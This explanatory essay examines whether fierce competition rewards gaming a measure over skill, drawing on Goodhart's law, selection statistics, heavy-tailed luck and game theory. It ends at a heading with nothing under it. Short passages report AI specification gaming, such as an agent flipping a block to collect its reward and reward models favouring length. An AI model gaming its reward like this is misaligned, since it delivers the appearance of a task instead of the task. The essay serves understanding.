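# Whether intense competition rewards gaming the system over skill

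## What the claim says and what would test it

Gaming a selection system means raising the score that decides who wins without getting correspondingly better at what the score is meant to measure. Schools, employers, sports bodies and research funders use tests or rankings to pick a few people from many, and AI developers compare models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. A common complaint is that as competition gets tougher, a growing share of places goes to people who are good at the ranking rather than the work. This complaint combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

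### One contest, three claims

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a translation agency for 10 jobs. Each takes one written test, marked out of 100, and the agency hires the 10 highest scorers. The selection ratio is the share of applicants hired, here 1%, and a low ratio means intense competition. Skill is the ability the contest is meant to identify, here translating well on the job, and the measure is the test score.

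An applicant who spends the spring translating newspaper articles will probably improve both their skill and their score, so this isn't gaming. But if the agency takes its test passages every year from the same three novels, all of which exist in published translations, an applicant can memorise those translations and gain marks without translating any better. This kind of gaming is called rule exploitation, which follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. Gaming that breaks the rules, such as buying a stolen copy of the test or sending a cousin to sit it, is cheating. Much real preparation combines gaming with improvement in skill. If a cramming course adds 20 marks to a person's score but only 5 marks' worth of ability, the other 15 are gaming.

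Three different things might now be true of this contest:

- **Incentive effect:** the same applicants game more because the stakes are higher.
- **Selection effect:** those who game make up a larger share of the winners than of the entrants.
- **Displacement:** the winners are less skilled than those a milder or better-measured contest would have chosen.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. In it, honest scores match skill exactly and follow a normal curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of applicants would honestly score between 40 and 60. Memorising the novels adds 15 marks.

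Last year the agency had 500 jobs and nobody memorised the novels. This year it has 10 jobs and all 1,000 applicants memorise the novels, so the incentive effect is about as large as it could be. Yet everyone's score rises by the same 15 marks, so the ranking stays the same and the jobs go to the same ten people who would have got them in an honest test. The applicants have wasted many evenings, and the agency may wrongly believe that translators are improving, but it has hired the right people. This result depends on equal gains. If memorising adds 25 marks for people with free evenings and 5 for people without, the ranking changes even though everyone games the test, and simply counting who gamed won't reveal the change.

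Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants memorise the novels out of habit, however many jobs there are, and that they are no better or worse at translating than the rest. With ten jobs available, they take about eight. With 500, they take about 92, or 18%. The gamers' share of the winners rises steeply as the number of jobs falls, even though nobody changes their behaviour.

*Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this point about incentives in general. People may chase a reward deliberately, drift towards whatever has worked for them before, or already be the sort of person the reward favours. Drift counts as an incentive effect too, since the same person comes to game more, knowingly or not. When video makers earn money by the view, those who naturally write titles a little closer to clickbait gain viewers and influence, even if none of them sets out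 to write clickbait. The essay argues from examples and offers no measurements. The logic doesn't depend on measurements, but they are needed to establish the size of the effect.

A selection effect need not leave the agency with less skilled translators. If the 100 memorisers happen to be the 100 best translators, who prepare for everything, all ten winners are gamers and also the ten most skilled people in the pool. If memorisers are no more skilled than anyone else, there is displacement, because the ten winners have an average skill of about 71, compared with 77 for the ten who would have won on a test that could not be gamed.

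Comparing the tough contest with a milder one can reverse the answer. The 500 people hired in the year of plentiful jobs, with the same 100 memorisers among them, would have an average skill of about 57. The tough contest therefore picks less skilled people than it could have, but more skilled people than the easy one did. The claim that fiercer competition produces less able winners could refer to either comparison, and it is much harder to establish that winners get worse in absolute terms as places get scarcer. "Milder" can also mean a smaller prize for the same ten jobs. If the smaller prize leaves nobody willing to learn three novels by heart, the milder contest does choose more skilled people.

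Displacement can also happen without gaming. A test of rare vocabulary might select poor translators even if every candidate is honest. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of gaming until someone has ruled out a bad test.

*Systems Get Gamed*, by the economist Arnold Kling, combines three claims, as is usual in this argument, that people learn to game systems, that gamers get ahead, and that better people lose their places. Kling argues that systems decay as a result, and that academic life, which once raised brilliant scholars, now favours conformists. He thinks an independent-minded scholar who could have won a prestigious chair in 1950 would now drop out before applying for a first post. His evidence is personal experience, such as watching one well-connected professor's students take the good jobs in macroeconomics. But Kling does not blame competition itself. He thinks consumer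 markets are harder to game than central plans, because a nail factory that has to sell its nails must make ones people want, while a factory with a quota by number can make tiny ones. On that view, the problem is how poorly the measure matches the purpose, and tougher competition on a good measure might do no harm.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers who make the complaint usually cite one of two "laws" from the 1970s. Neither is about who wins.

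Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding to argue for lifting its direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years of the controls being lifted, bank lending and the broad measure of money had grown far faster than the relationship predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled noticing that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank preferred as its indicator. He put the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank published the conference papers the next year, and it lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience"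 as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law, as usually quoted from 1975, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His later version is blunter and says the regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it for control. Competition is part of his explanation of the British case. He thought banks fought so hard for market share that some borrowers could profit by depositing their loans back in a bank, which swelled the figures. But he did not ask whether the banks that gained share were worse at banking than the ones that lost it, and the answer does not follow from his law.

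The version of Goodhart's law most people know today, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an encyclopedia entry written with AI in mind, applies the idea more broadly, to any proxy under "optimization pressure", whether or not a government or an economy is involved. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that the term now covers several distinct failures, and they build on an earlier list of at least four mechanisms. Some of these mechanisms can operate without anyone gaming the measure. A measure's breakdown under heavy use is therefore consistent with the complaint about competition, but is not evidence for it.

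Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, published the best-known version of his law in 1976, though earlier versions date back to 1969. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell's law is closer to the complaint than Goodhart's law is because, under it, corruption grows with the weight placed on the number. That makes it a version of the incentive effect. Campbell's examples include police forces under pressure to raise the proportion of crimes they solved. Some burglars could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries, a few of which they had probably not committed. Such confessions improved the force's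 figures while making justice worse. Campbell did not examine whether the officers who arranged them were promoted faster than better detectives, and he described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal.

### Where skill ends and gaming begins

All of this assumes that an observer can tell gaming from skill, and often people who know a contest well cannot agree on it.

At the 2012 London Olympics, four pairs in the women's doubles badminton seemed to be trying to lose matches. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), officials accused them of wanting to manipulate the draw for the knockout rounds. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs the next day, and its *London 2012* (2012) lists one of the charges as "not using one's best efforts to win a match". Since the players' code contained that rule, the pairs were cheating. Without that rule, the same play would be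 rule exploitation, because the tournament format gave the pairs a reason to lose. And if the point of an Olympic tournament is to win a medal, choosing when to lose looks rather like good strategy, as when a distance runner saves energy in a heat.

Philosophers of sport have argued over such cases for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes formalists, who think a sport consists only of its written rules, conventionalists, who add the players' unwritten customs, and broad internalists, who think both rules and customs should be judged by the sport's purpose. In an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn, Louisville's Reddy Mack had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher so that a teammate could score behind him. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack, having scored, was no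 longer a base runner. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. A strict formalist would say the umpire had no grounds for the call. The philosopher John Russell defends it, arguing that baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and that allowing the move would have turned the game into a long wrestling match.

Purposes are also open to dispute. Critics of broad internalism object that its principles are too vague to guide real decisions. Oliver Leaman has argued that cheating can become part of the skill of a game if every competitor knows it is an option. Pressure that breaks no rule, such as coughing as an opponent is about to putt, arguably tests a golfer's nerve but makes the match a poorer test of golf.

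Schools have the same difficulty. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the test. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that test, and they had delivered them. Most people thought it scandalous, but Campbell noted that educators were still debating whether practice on similar questions from other tests was acceptable. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that even when a test closely matches the syllabus, scores can rise by more than pupils have learned.

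Gaming is also hard to tell from skill when the competitor is a machine. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an AI agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over instead. They regard this as a good sign if the aim is to find out whether a learning method can discover high-scoring behaviour, but as a fault if the aim is to get the blocks stacked. They know of no objective way to separate such tricks from welcome surprises.

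Anyone studying a contest therefore has to write down its purpose before looking at the winners. Otherwise they can too easily call any winner they dislike a gamer. Even the translation agency is a less clear case than it seemed. If its clients want new work to agree with existing published translations, then knowing those translations well is part of the job, and the applicants who memorised them are good applicants.

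### What evidence each claim needs

Testing the incentive effect means comparing contests with different stakes. Ideally a researcher would assign applicants at random to a contest with 500 places or one with 10 and count the gaming in each. A contest can be tougher because it has more rivals for each place or because the prize is bigger, and a study that changes both at once can't show which mattered. The researcher also has to look equally hard for gaming in both contests, since organisers often police important contests more closely and so catch more people. Campbell offered a rough comparison from Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, although the voting had far more safeguards. He reasoned that votes decided jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided very little. However, distrust is only an indirect sign of corruption.

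To test for the selection effect, someone has to compare winners with all entrants, which means learning how many of the losers gamed the system. Finding that six of ten prizewinners cheated is no evidence that cheating helped anyone win if six in ten of the whole field cheated too.

Displacement is the hardest to show, because it requires a second measure of skill that is hard to game. The agency could ask its applicants, without warning, to translate a passage from a novel that nobody has yet translated, with no consequences for how they do. Education researchers similarly compare the trend on a high-stakes exam with the trend on a test that schools have little reason to prepare for, which in the United States is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress. If scores rise sharply on the exam and barely change on the other test, the exam scores are probably inflated. But average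 scores can be inflated without changing the ranking, as happened when all 1,000 applicants learned the novels, so the researcher still needs both scores for each person, including the people who lost. Employers rarely learn how well the applicants they turned away would have worked.

The evidence comes from statistical and economic models, simulations, laboratory experiments, sports data, hiring studies, records from organisations, and retests and audits of AI systems. The models and simulations can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether those assumptions hold anywhere.

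## The statistics of choosing the top scorers

The simplest model of a contest treats each applicant's score as skill plus gaming. At the translation agency, gaming added either 15 marks or nothing. Suppose instead that everyone games to some degree, that skill and gaming both follow normal curves, and that the two are independent, so good and bad translators game equally on average. An exact formula then gives the winners' expected skill at any selection ratio.

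### A formula from animal breeding

Animal breeders have the same problem as the agency. They want cows with good genes, but they can only measure things like milk yield, which also depends on feed and weather. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives the breeders' formula for the gain from selection as intensity times accuracy times spread.

Intensity, written *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of those chosen exceeds the average of all entrants. If scores follow a normal curve, *i* depends only on the selection ratio, which is the share of entrants chosen. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by that ratio, which gives 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. Accuracy is the correlation between score and skill, and spread is the standard deviation of skill.

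The derivation is short. The people chosen score, on average, *i* standard deviations above the average entrant. Part of that lead is skill and part is gaming, and when the two are independent and normal, they contribute in proportion to their variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). So, counting from the average entrant:

mean skill of the chosen = *i* × (variance of skill) ÷ (standard deviation of the score)

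If skill and gaming each have a standard deviation of 1, their variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. If the agency hires the top 10%, its recruits have an average skill of 1.755 ÷ 1.414 = 1.24. If the contest is tougher and the agency hires only the top 1%, it gets better translators, with an average skill of 2.665 ÷ 1.414 = 1.88.

Tighter selection also chooses heavier gamers, which is a selection effect. With equal spreads, the winners' average gaming equals their average skill, so it also rises from 1.24 at the 10% ratio to 1.88 at the 1% ratio. Gaming also displaces skill, compared with a test that nobody can game. Such a test would have chosen people with an average skill of 1.755 at the 10% ratio and 2.665 at the 1% ratio, so the loss in average skill grows from 0.51 to 0.78.

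If tougher competition also doubles the spread of gaming, from 1 to 2, the standard deviation of the score becomes √5, or 2.236, and the average skill of the top 1% drops to 2.665 ÷ 2.236 = 1.19. The agency's recruits are then slightly less skilled on average than in the milder contest, where places were plentiful and the average was 1.24.

| Selection ratio | *i* | Mean skill of the chosen if gaming has a spread of 1 | Mean skill of the chosen if gaming has a spread of 2 |
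|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.755 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| 0.01% | 3.960 | 2.80 | 1.77 |

The last value of *i* comes from a fuller breeders' table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*. Within each column, tougher selection always raises skill. It can lower skill only if it also moves the contest far enough from the left column to the right. The spread of gaming must grow by 90% to cancel the benefit of going from 10% to 1%. But *i* rises more and more slowly as places get scarcer, so a smaller increase in the spread can cancel the benefit when a contest is already tough. A 48% increase would cancel the gain from going from 1% to 0.1%.

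The effect of gaming on who is selected depends on how much it varies among applicants, not on its average level, because equal gains don't change the ranking. A bigger prize might increase that variation if some applicants find gaming easier than others do.

Walsh warns that however hard a breeder selects, the response is small if little of the variation in the trait is heritable. To compensate, breeders usually improve accuracy by measuring more, for example by growing the same plant in several places or using records from an animal's relatives. The equivalent for the agency would be to set several tests. Averaging four tests would halve the spread of gaming and raise the average skill of the top 1% from 1.88 to 2.38, provided that a person's gain from gaming one test is unrelated to their gain from gaming the others.

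### When skill and gaming are linked

Assuming that skill and gaming are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Conscientious translators may also memorise novels more diligently, or weaker translators may memorise them because they need the help. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse normally distributed skill and gaming with a correlation in either direction. In their set-up, for a fixed selection ratio, the mean skill of those selected is *i* × (a + c) ÷ √(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of skill, b is the variance of gaming and c is their covariance, which is positive if skilled people game more.

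When both spreads are 1, c equals the correlation. At the 1% ratio, a correlation of +0.5 raises the winners' average skill from 1.88 to 2.31, because gaming then exaggerates real differences between applicants. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the average from 1.88 to 1.33. If tougher competition produced that negative correlation by drawing weak applicants into gaming, it would lose nearly all its advantage over the milder contest, where winners average 1.24, even if the spread of gaming stayed the same.

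The answer changes if the agency hires everyone above a fixed pass mark instead of filling a fixed number of jobs. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that in this case, when skill varies more than gaming, a positive link between the two lowers the expected skill of those who pass, because gaming makes up more of any given high score.

The formula also shows that, if nobody's behaviour changes, tougher competition lowers the average skill of those chosen only when a + c is negative. This means that each extra mark of skill goes with a drop of more than one mark in gaming, on average. With a gaming spread of 2 and a correlation of −0.6, the top 10% are 0.22 below the average applicant in skill, and the top 1% are 0.33 below. But on such a test, high scorers are on average worse translators than low scorers across the whole field, so the agency would do better to hire from the bottom of the list.

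When skill and gaming are independent among applicants, they are negatively correlated among the people hired. The correlation is −0.71 in the top 10% and −0.82 in the top 1%. Applicants with little of one needed a lot of the other to reach the cut-off, and the agency turned down those with little of either. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in the 1940s.

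Among the applicants, gaming and skill are not opposites, and bad translators are not especially drawn to gaming. But an office manager who knew only the agency's staff would notice that the worst translators gamed the most, and might conclude otherwise. The correlation among staff can even have the opposite sign from the correlation among applicants. If it is +0.5 among all applicants, so that better translators tend to game more, it is still −0.55 among the top 1%. Anyone who compares programmers a firm has already hired, some of them for winning coding contests, has to allow for the same effect.

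Scores also become less useful for ranking the winners against each other. The correlation between score and skill is 0.71 among all applicants, 0.38 in the top 10% and 0.30 in the top 1%. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with normal distributions this correlation approaches zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly, and they consider this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign" because the average skill of the winners keeps rising. The agency therefore has little reason to worry about whether its top ten belong in the top ten, but their order is weak evidence of who is more skilled.

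### Heavy tails

All of this assumes a normal curve, under which extreme values are very rare. Many real quantities, including wealth and the sizes of firms, have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. If the part of the score that isn't skill has a heavy tail, tougher selection can lower the skill of the winners even if nobody changes their behaviour.

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) demonstrated this with a simulated industry of 50 firms. Each firm is equally likely to have high skill, worth 1, or low skill, worth 0. Its performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms go out of business, and new firms replace them. On average, half of the new firms have high skill. In the main version, a firm draws its luck once, when it enters, and keeps it for life.

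When luck followed a normal curve, the share of highly skilled firms rose throughout the 100 periods. When luck followed a very heavy-tailed curve, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose, then fell back close to its starting level of 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

Since a firm's performance never changes in this version, surviving many periods is the same as meeting one very high threshold, so the calculation also applies to a single contest. With the same two levels of skill and two kinds of luck, the share of winners who are highly skilled is as follows.

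| Share of entrants chosen | Highly skilled winners, normal luck | Highly skilled winners, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 65% |
| 10% | 87% | 57% |
| 1% | 95% | 51% |

With heavy-tailed luck, this contest's best result is two thirds, reached when about 37% of the entrants are chosen. The further the share chosen falls below that, the less skilled the winners are.

At first the bar is low and mostly removes unskilled firms. The unskilled firms that remain have had enormous luck, so they are far above the bar. The skilled firms needed less luck to get this far, so more of them are only a little above the bar and are removed next as it rises. Once the bar is very high, all the survivors have had enormous luck, and skill makes almost no difference. Under this heavy-tailed curve, a firm whose luck is above 1,000 has about a 99.9% chance of being above 1,001 as well, so very few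 firms need the extra 1 from skill to clear a bar at that height.

Denrell and colleagues generalize this into a condition on a distribution's hazard function, which measures, at each level, how concentrated the cases above that level are just over it. If the hazard function always rises, as it does for the normal curve, stricter selection keeps raising the share of skilled firms. If it eventually falls, as it does for several heavy-tailed distributions that economists use to describe incomes and firm sizes, the share eventually drops. If it is constant, as it is for the exponential distribution, the share levels off.

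In another version, each firm draws new luck every period. The share of skilled firms then rose steadily under both kinds of luck, and Denrell and colleagues prove that this holds for any continuous distribution. Each period is a new test that a skilled firm is more likely to survive than an unskilled one. One very lucky draw helps a firm for only one period, so an unskilled firm has to be lucky repeatedly to last 100 periods. The early tests, when the bar is still moderate, are especially informative about skill.

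The decline can occur even when luck is not completely permanent. In simulations where 35% of firms failed each period and the survivors carried over 90% of their performance and added fresh luck, the share eventually fell. When they carried over 80%, it levelled off. The decline also occurred when new firms could usually copy the skill of survivors, and when skill followed a normal curve instead of having two levels. It disappeared when firms had to meet a fixed standard rather than beat each other, because the performance needed to survive then stopped rising.

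*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the bar rises without limit, the average true value of those who clear it falls back to the average of the whole pool. In a contest where gaming is the error, selection this tough picks winners no more skilled on average than a lottery would. It can't do worse than a lottery while skill and gaming are independent, because extra skill never makes an entrant less likely to clear the bar.

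A contest can do worse than a lottery only if the errors in its scores are linked to skill. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the least valuable options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average value of the selected options falls without limit. In a similar case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, low skill goes with large errors, and the average skill of the winners falls to the minimum possible.

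El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% can be counter-productive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule comes from a case in which the goal has a ceiling and the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law. If skill and errors are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 is excellent, and the average skill of those chosen keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If skill has a heavier tail than the errors, the very top scores become an almost perfect guide to it. Choosing the most extreme performer may therefore be exactly right in a field where a few people are a thousand times more productive than the rest.

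### From luck to gaming

Denrell and colleagues wrote about luck, so applying their result to gaming is an analogy. Luck and gaming both add to a score without adding skill, and the arithmetic is the same for both, but only gaming is a choice. The paper lists the conditions under which the decline it describes occurs, so readers can check how well gaming meets them.

The decline occurs only if gaming occasionally raises a score enormously. That can't happen on the agency's test, where a candidate with a stolen copy can score no more than 100. Citation counts and sales have no such ceiling. Denrell and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to academic careers, since publications and citations are both heavy-tailed. But a heavy-tailed score doesn't prove that the gains from gaming are heavy-tailed, because skill could be producing the extreme values.

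Differences in skill must also be too small to explain the extremes. Denrell and colleagues give sprinting as a case where this condition fails, because someone who normally takes 15 seconds to run 100 metres won't finish in under 10 by luck. Gaming can do more than luck here, since the same runner could finish in under 10 seconds by starting halfway down the track.

The advantage also has to last. An applicant who has memorised the agency's three novels keeps the advantage for as long as the agency uses them, so a second test is a fresh draw only if it comes from another text, such as an unpublished novel. The analogy probably understates the problem of gaming here, because some people may be good at gaming in general and find out where the next test comes from as easily as they did the last. If they gain as much on every test, no number of retests will separate them from good translators,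 whereas in the simulation retests always separate skill from luck.

The remaining condition, that entrants have to beat each other rather than meet a fixed standard, is true of any contest with a set number of places.

Gaming also differs from luck in two ways that the paper doesn't model. Extreme scores attract suspicion, so organisers may catch the largest gains from gaming and cut off the tail of the distribution. Gaming may also increase with the size of the prize, while luck doesn't. The simulation therefore shows that a heavy-tailed, lasting advantage is enough to make tougher selection backfire, but whether gaming has such a tail anywhere has to be measured.

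Kwa and colleagues measured tails in one setting, the reward models that developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model is a second AI model that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They examined the scores that two fairly small reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some of them random strings and some written by a chatbot. The scores for the chatbot's texts were roughly normal, and the results overall were consistent with light tails. That suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it, since the researchers examined the scores and not the gap between the scores and real quality. Their theorems about selection also require the errors to be independent of quality, and they point out that this is probably not the case.

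### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These results help distinguish the different failures called Goodhart's law. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) identifies four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The selection formula describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Choosing by a score means choosing partly for whatever makes the score differ from the goal, so the winners are less good than their scores suggest. Garrabrant's example is basketball, where height helps but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a shorter star. This happens with every imperfect measure, and he considers it by far the most benign of the four forms because the highest scorer is still the best bet. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is just the error anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation, and that the name "Goodhart" should mean something going unexpectedly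 wrong. The objection is fair when applied to competition, because regressional loss explains why winners fall short of their scores but never by itself makes a tougher contest choose worse people than a milder one.

The extremal form can, because the relationship between score and goal holds for ordinary scores but breaks down for extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because the change is sudden. Garrabrant notes that the extremal form doesn't arise in the simple normal case. The industry with heavy-tailed luck is an example of it because a very high score there means something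 different from a fairly high one, even though performance is still skill plus something independent of skill.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more drastic case, in which a system recommended content to a user and its designers used a measure of the user's satisfaction that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. In such cases, Garrabrant advises taking an option that scores high, but not so high that it lies outside the range where anyone has checked the measure.

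Causal failure occurs when someone acts to change a measure rather than only selecting by it. Garrabrant imagines someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favor length, and selecting answers with that model then produces longer ones that are no better. An agency that only ranks its applicants is not intervening in this way, but the applicants may be. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who teaches pupils general test-taking skills. Before the training, results on two different tests agreed partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, and afterward they agree less.

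The adversarial form is what people usually mean by gaming. People who are being selected on a measure have a reason to learn what it is and raise their score, as when hopeful basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such people often exploit the other three forms. When the spread of gaming among applicants doubles, the regressional loss gets worse, which is why the average skill of the agency's top 1% fell from 1.88 to 1.19. An applicant who finds a trick with no upper limit can cause an extremal failure.

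This also limits what anyone can learn about a measure before using it. A correlation of 0.9 in a trial with nothing at stake is weak evidence of what the correlation will be once jobs depend on the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly cautions that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and that the regularities it measured might break down for models that could. Garrabrant offers few remedies for the adversarial form. One is to keep the measure secret, which for the agency would mean not letting applicants find out which three novels it uses.

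## Models of competitors who choose between skill and gaming

The selection formula shows what happens if the spread of gaming doubles. To explain what would make it double, economists use game theory models in which each competitor weighs the downsides of gaming against a better chance of winning, knowing that rivals are doing the same.

### A doping game

Two equally fast runners, Ann and Beth, race for a prize worth 1. Before the race, each decides in secret whether to take a drug. Doping costs *c*, which includes the harm to health and the risk of a ban. A doped runner always beats a clean one, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Ann's expected payoffs are:

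| | Beth stays clean | Beth dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays clean | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ann dopes | 1 − *c* | 1/2 − *c* |

Doping raises Ann's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 if Beth is clean, and from 0 to 1/2 if Beth is doped. It adds 1/2 either way, so when *c* is below 1/2, Ann does better by doping, whatever Beth does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Beth is in the same position, so both dope. Each still wins half the time but ends up with 1/2 − *c* instead of 1/2. As when every applicant memorised the novels, everyone games the system and the ranking stays the same.

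If the prize is worth *V* instead of 1, doping is dominant when *c* is below *V*/2, so a big enough prize makes both runners dope. Adding rivals, by contrast, can reduce the share of runners who dope. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and ten equal runners compete for a single prize of 1. Three of them dope, and each of the three has a one in three chance of winning. A fourth doper would have a one in four chance, for an expected prize of 0.25, which is less than *c*. Only 30% of the runners dope, whereas both would in a two-runner race, but the winner is still certain to be a doper.

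Now suppose Ann is the better runner and wins 70% of races when both are clean or both are doped. If doping costs each of them 0.2, both dope and Ann still wins 70% of the time. But suppose Ann has more to lose from a ban, so doping costs her 0.8 and Beth 0.2. Doping can raise Ann's chance of winning by at most 0.7, so she stays clean, while Beth dopes and wins every race. If the costs are reversed, Ann dopes, Beth stays clean, and Ann wins every race, so the better runner wins more reliably than she would without doping.

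When doping costs Ann more than it costs Beth, Ann's chance of winning falls and then recovers as the prize grows. If the prize is worth less than about 0.29, neither dopes, and Ann wins 70% of the time. Between 0.29 and 1.14, only Beth dopes, and she always wins. Above 1.14, both dope, and Ann again wins 70% of the time. A study that compared only the smallest and largest prizes would find far more doping but no change in how often Ann wins.

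The runners may also respond differently to the drug. Suppose Ann always runs 100 metres in 10.0 seconds when clean and Beth in 10.1, and that the drug takes 0.1 seconds off Ann's time and 0.3 off Beth's. If Beth dopes, she runs 9.8 and beats Ann even if Ann dopes too and runs 9.9, so raising the prize cannot put Ann back in front. The game assumes what athletes gain and lose by doping, so surveys and tests are needed to estimate how many real athletes dope.

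### Work that the measure misses

Gaming can also take time away from useful work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one of them. The translation agency, for example, might be able to count the pages its staff translate but not easily check their accuracy. A translator on a fixed salary who is content to work a normal week has no reason to favour speed over accuracy, and may as well divide the time as the agency asks. If the agency starts paying by the page, the translator loses money for every hour spent checking a translation.

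If a translator finds an hour spent on accuracy exactly as tiring as an hour spent producing pages, even a small bonus per page leads them to put all their effort into page count. If inaccurate translations are also worthless, the agency does best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom therefore argue that so many jobs pay a flat salary because strong rewards for the measurable part of the work would ruin the rest.

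Their model has one worker and no contest. A contest for promotion, like the bonus, makes each extra page worth more, so the model supports the incentive effect. But it doesn't show who gets promoted. If all translators neglect accuracy to the same degree, the agency's clients suffer, but the fastest translators still rank highest.

### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) adds differences in how well people can game. Each person in the model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the resulting action and tries to infer the natural one. For the agency's applicants, the natural action is the score they would get honestly.

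In the leading example, which Frankel and Kartik (2020) set out in slides for a later paper, a person chooses a score to maximise:

stakes × (the observer's estimate of the natural score) − (marks added by gaming)² ÷ gaming ability

Because the cost depends on the square of the marks added, each extra mark costs more than the one before. Suppose the observer's estimate rises by some fixed weight for each extra mark in the score. The person keeps adding marks until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which gives:

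marks added = ½ × stakes × weight × gaming ability

Higher stakes therefore magnify differences in gaming ability but not in natural scores, so an observer learns more from the score about gaming ability and less about the natural score. If everyone had the same gaming ability, everyone would add the same number of marks, and the observer could subtract them.

As gaming spreads the scores out, a sensible observer also adjusts by giving each mark less weight, which makes gaming less worthwhile. The table shows the resulting equilibrium when natural scores and gaming ability are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1.

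| Stakes | Weight per mark | Spread of gaming | Correlation of score with natural score | Correlation of score with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The last two rows have the same spreads of gaming as the selection table, where increasing the spread from 1 to 2 cancelled the benefit of tougher selection. In this model the stakes have to rise fivefold to double the spread, because the observer's growing distrust limits gaming. If an employer kept giving each mark the same weight, doubling the stakes would double the spread.

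Frankel and Kartik prove the general result for a broad class of payoffs, not just for squared costs and normal curves. They also find that making a score easier to manipulate makes it less informative, as raising the stakes does. Showing the score to more people, they note, can make it less informative for those who already see it. If other agencies start hiring from the translation agency's published results, applicants have more to gain from a high mark, and the agency learns less about them than it did when it kept the results to itself.

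Credit scores are a standard example. Lenders use them to estimate how likely someone is to default, based partly on how much of their available credit the person uses. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes how consumers can improve that figure by spreading the same spending over several cards, without reducing their risk of default. Only some borrowers know this trick, so a good score partly reflects knowledge of credit scoring.

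### Giving the measure less weight

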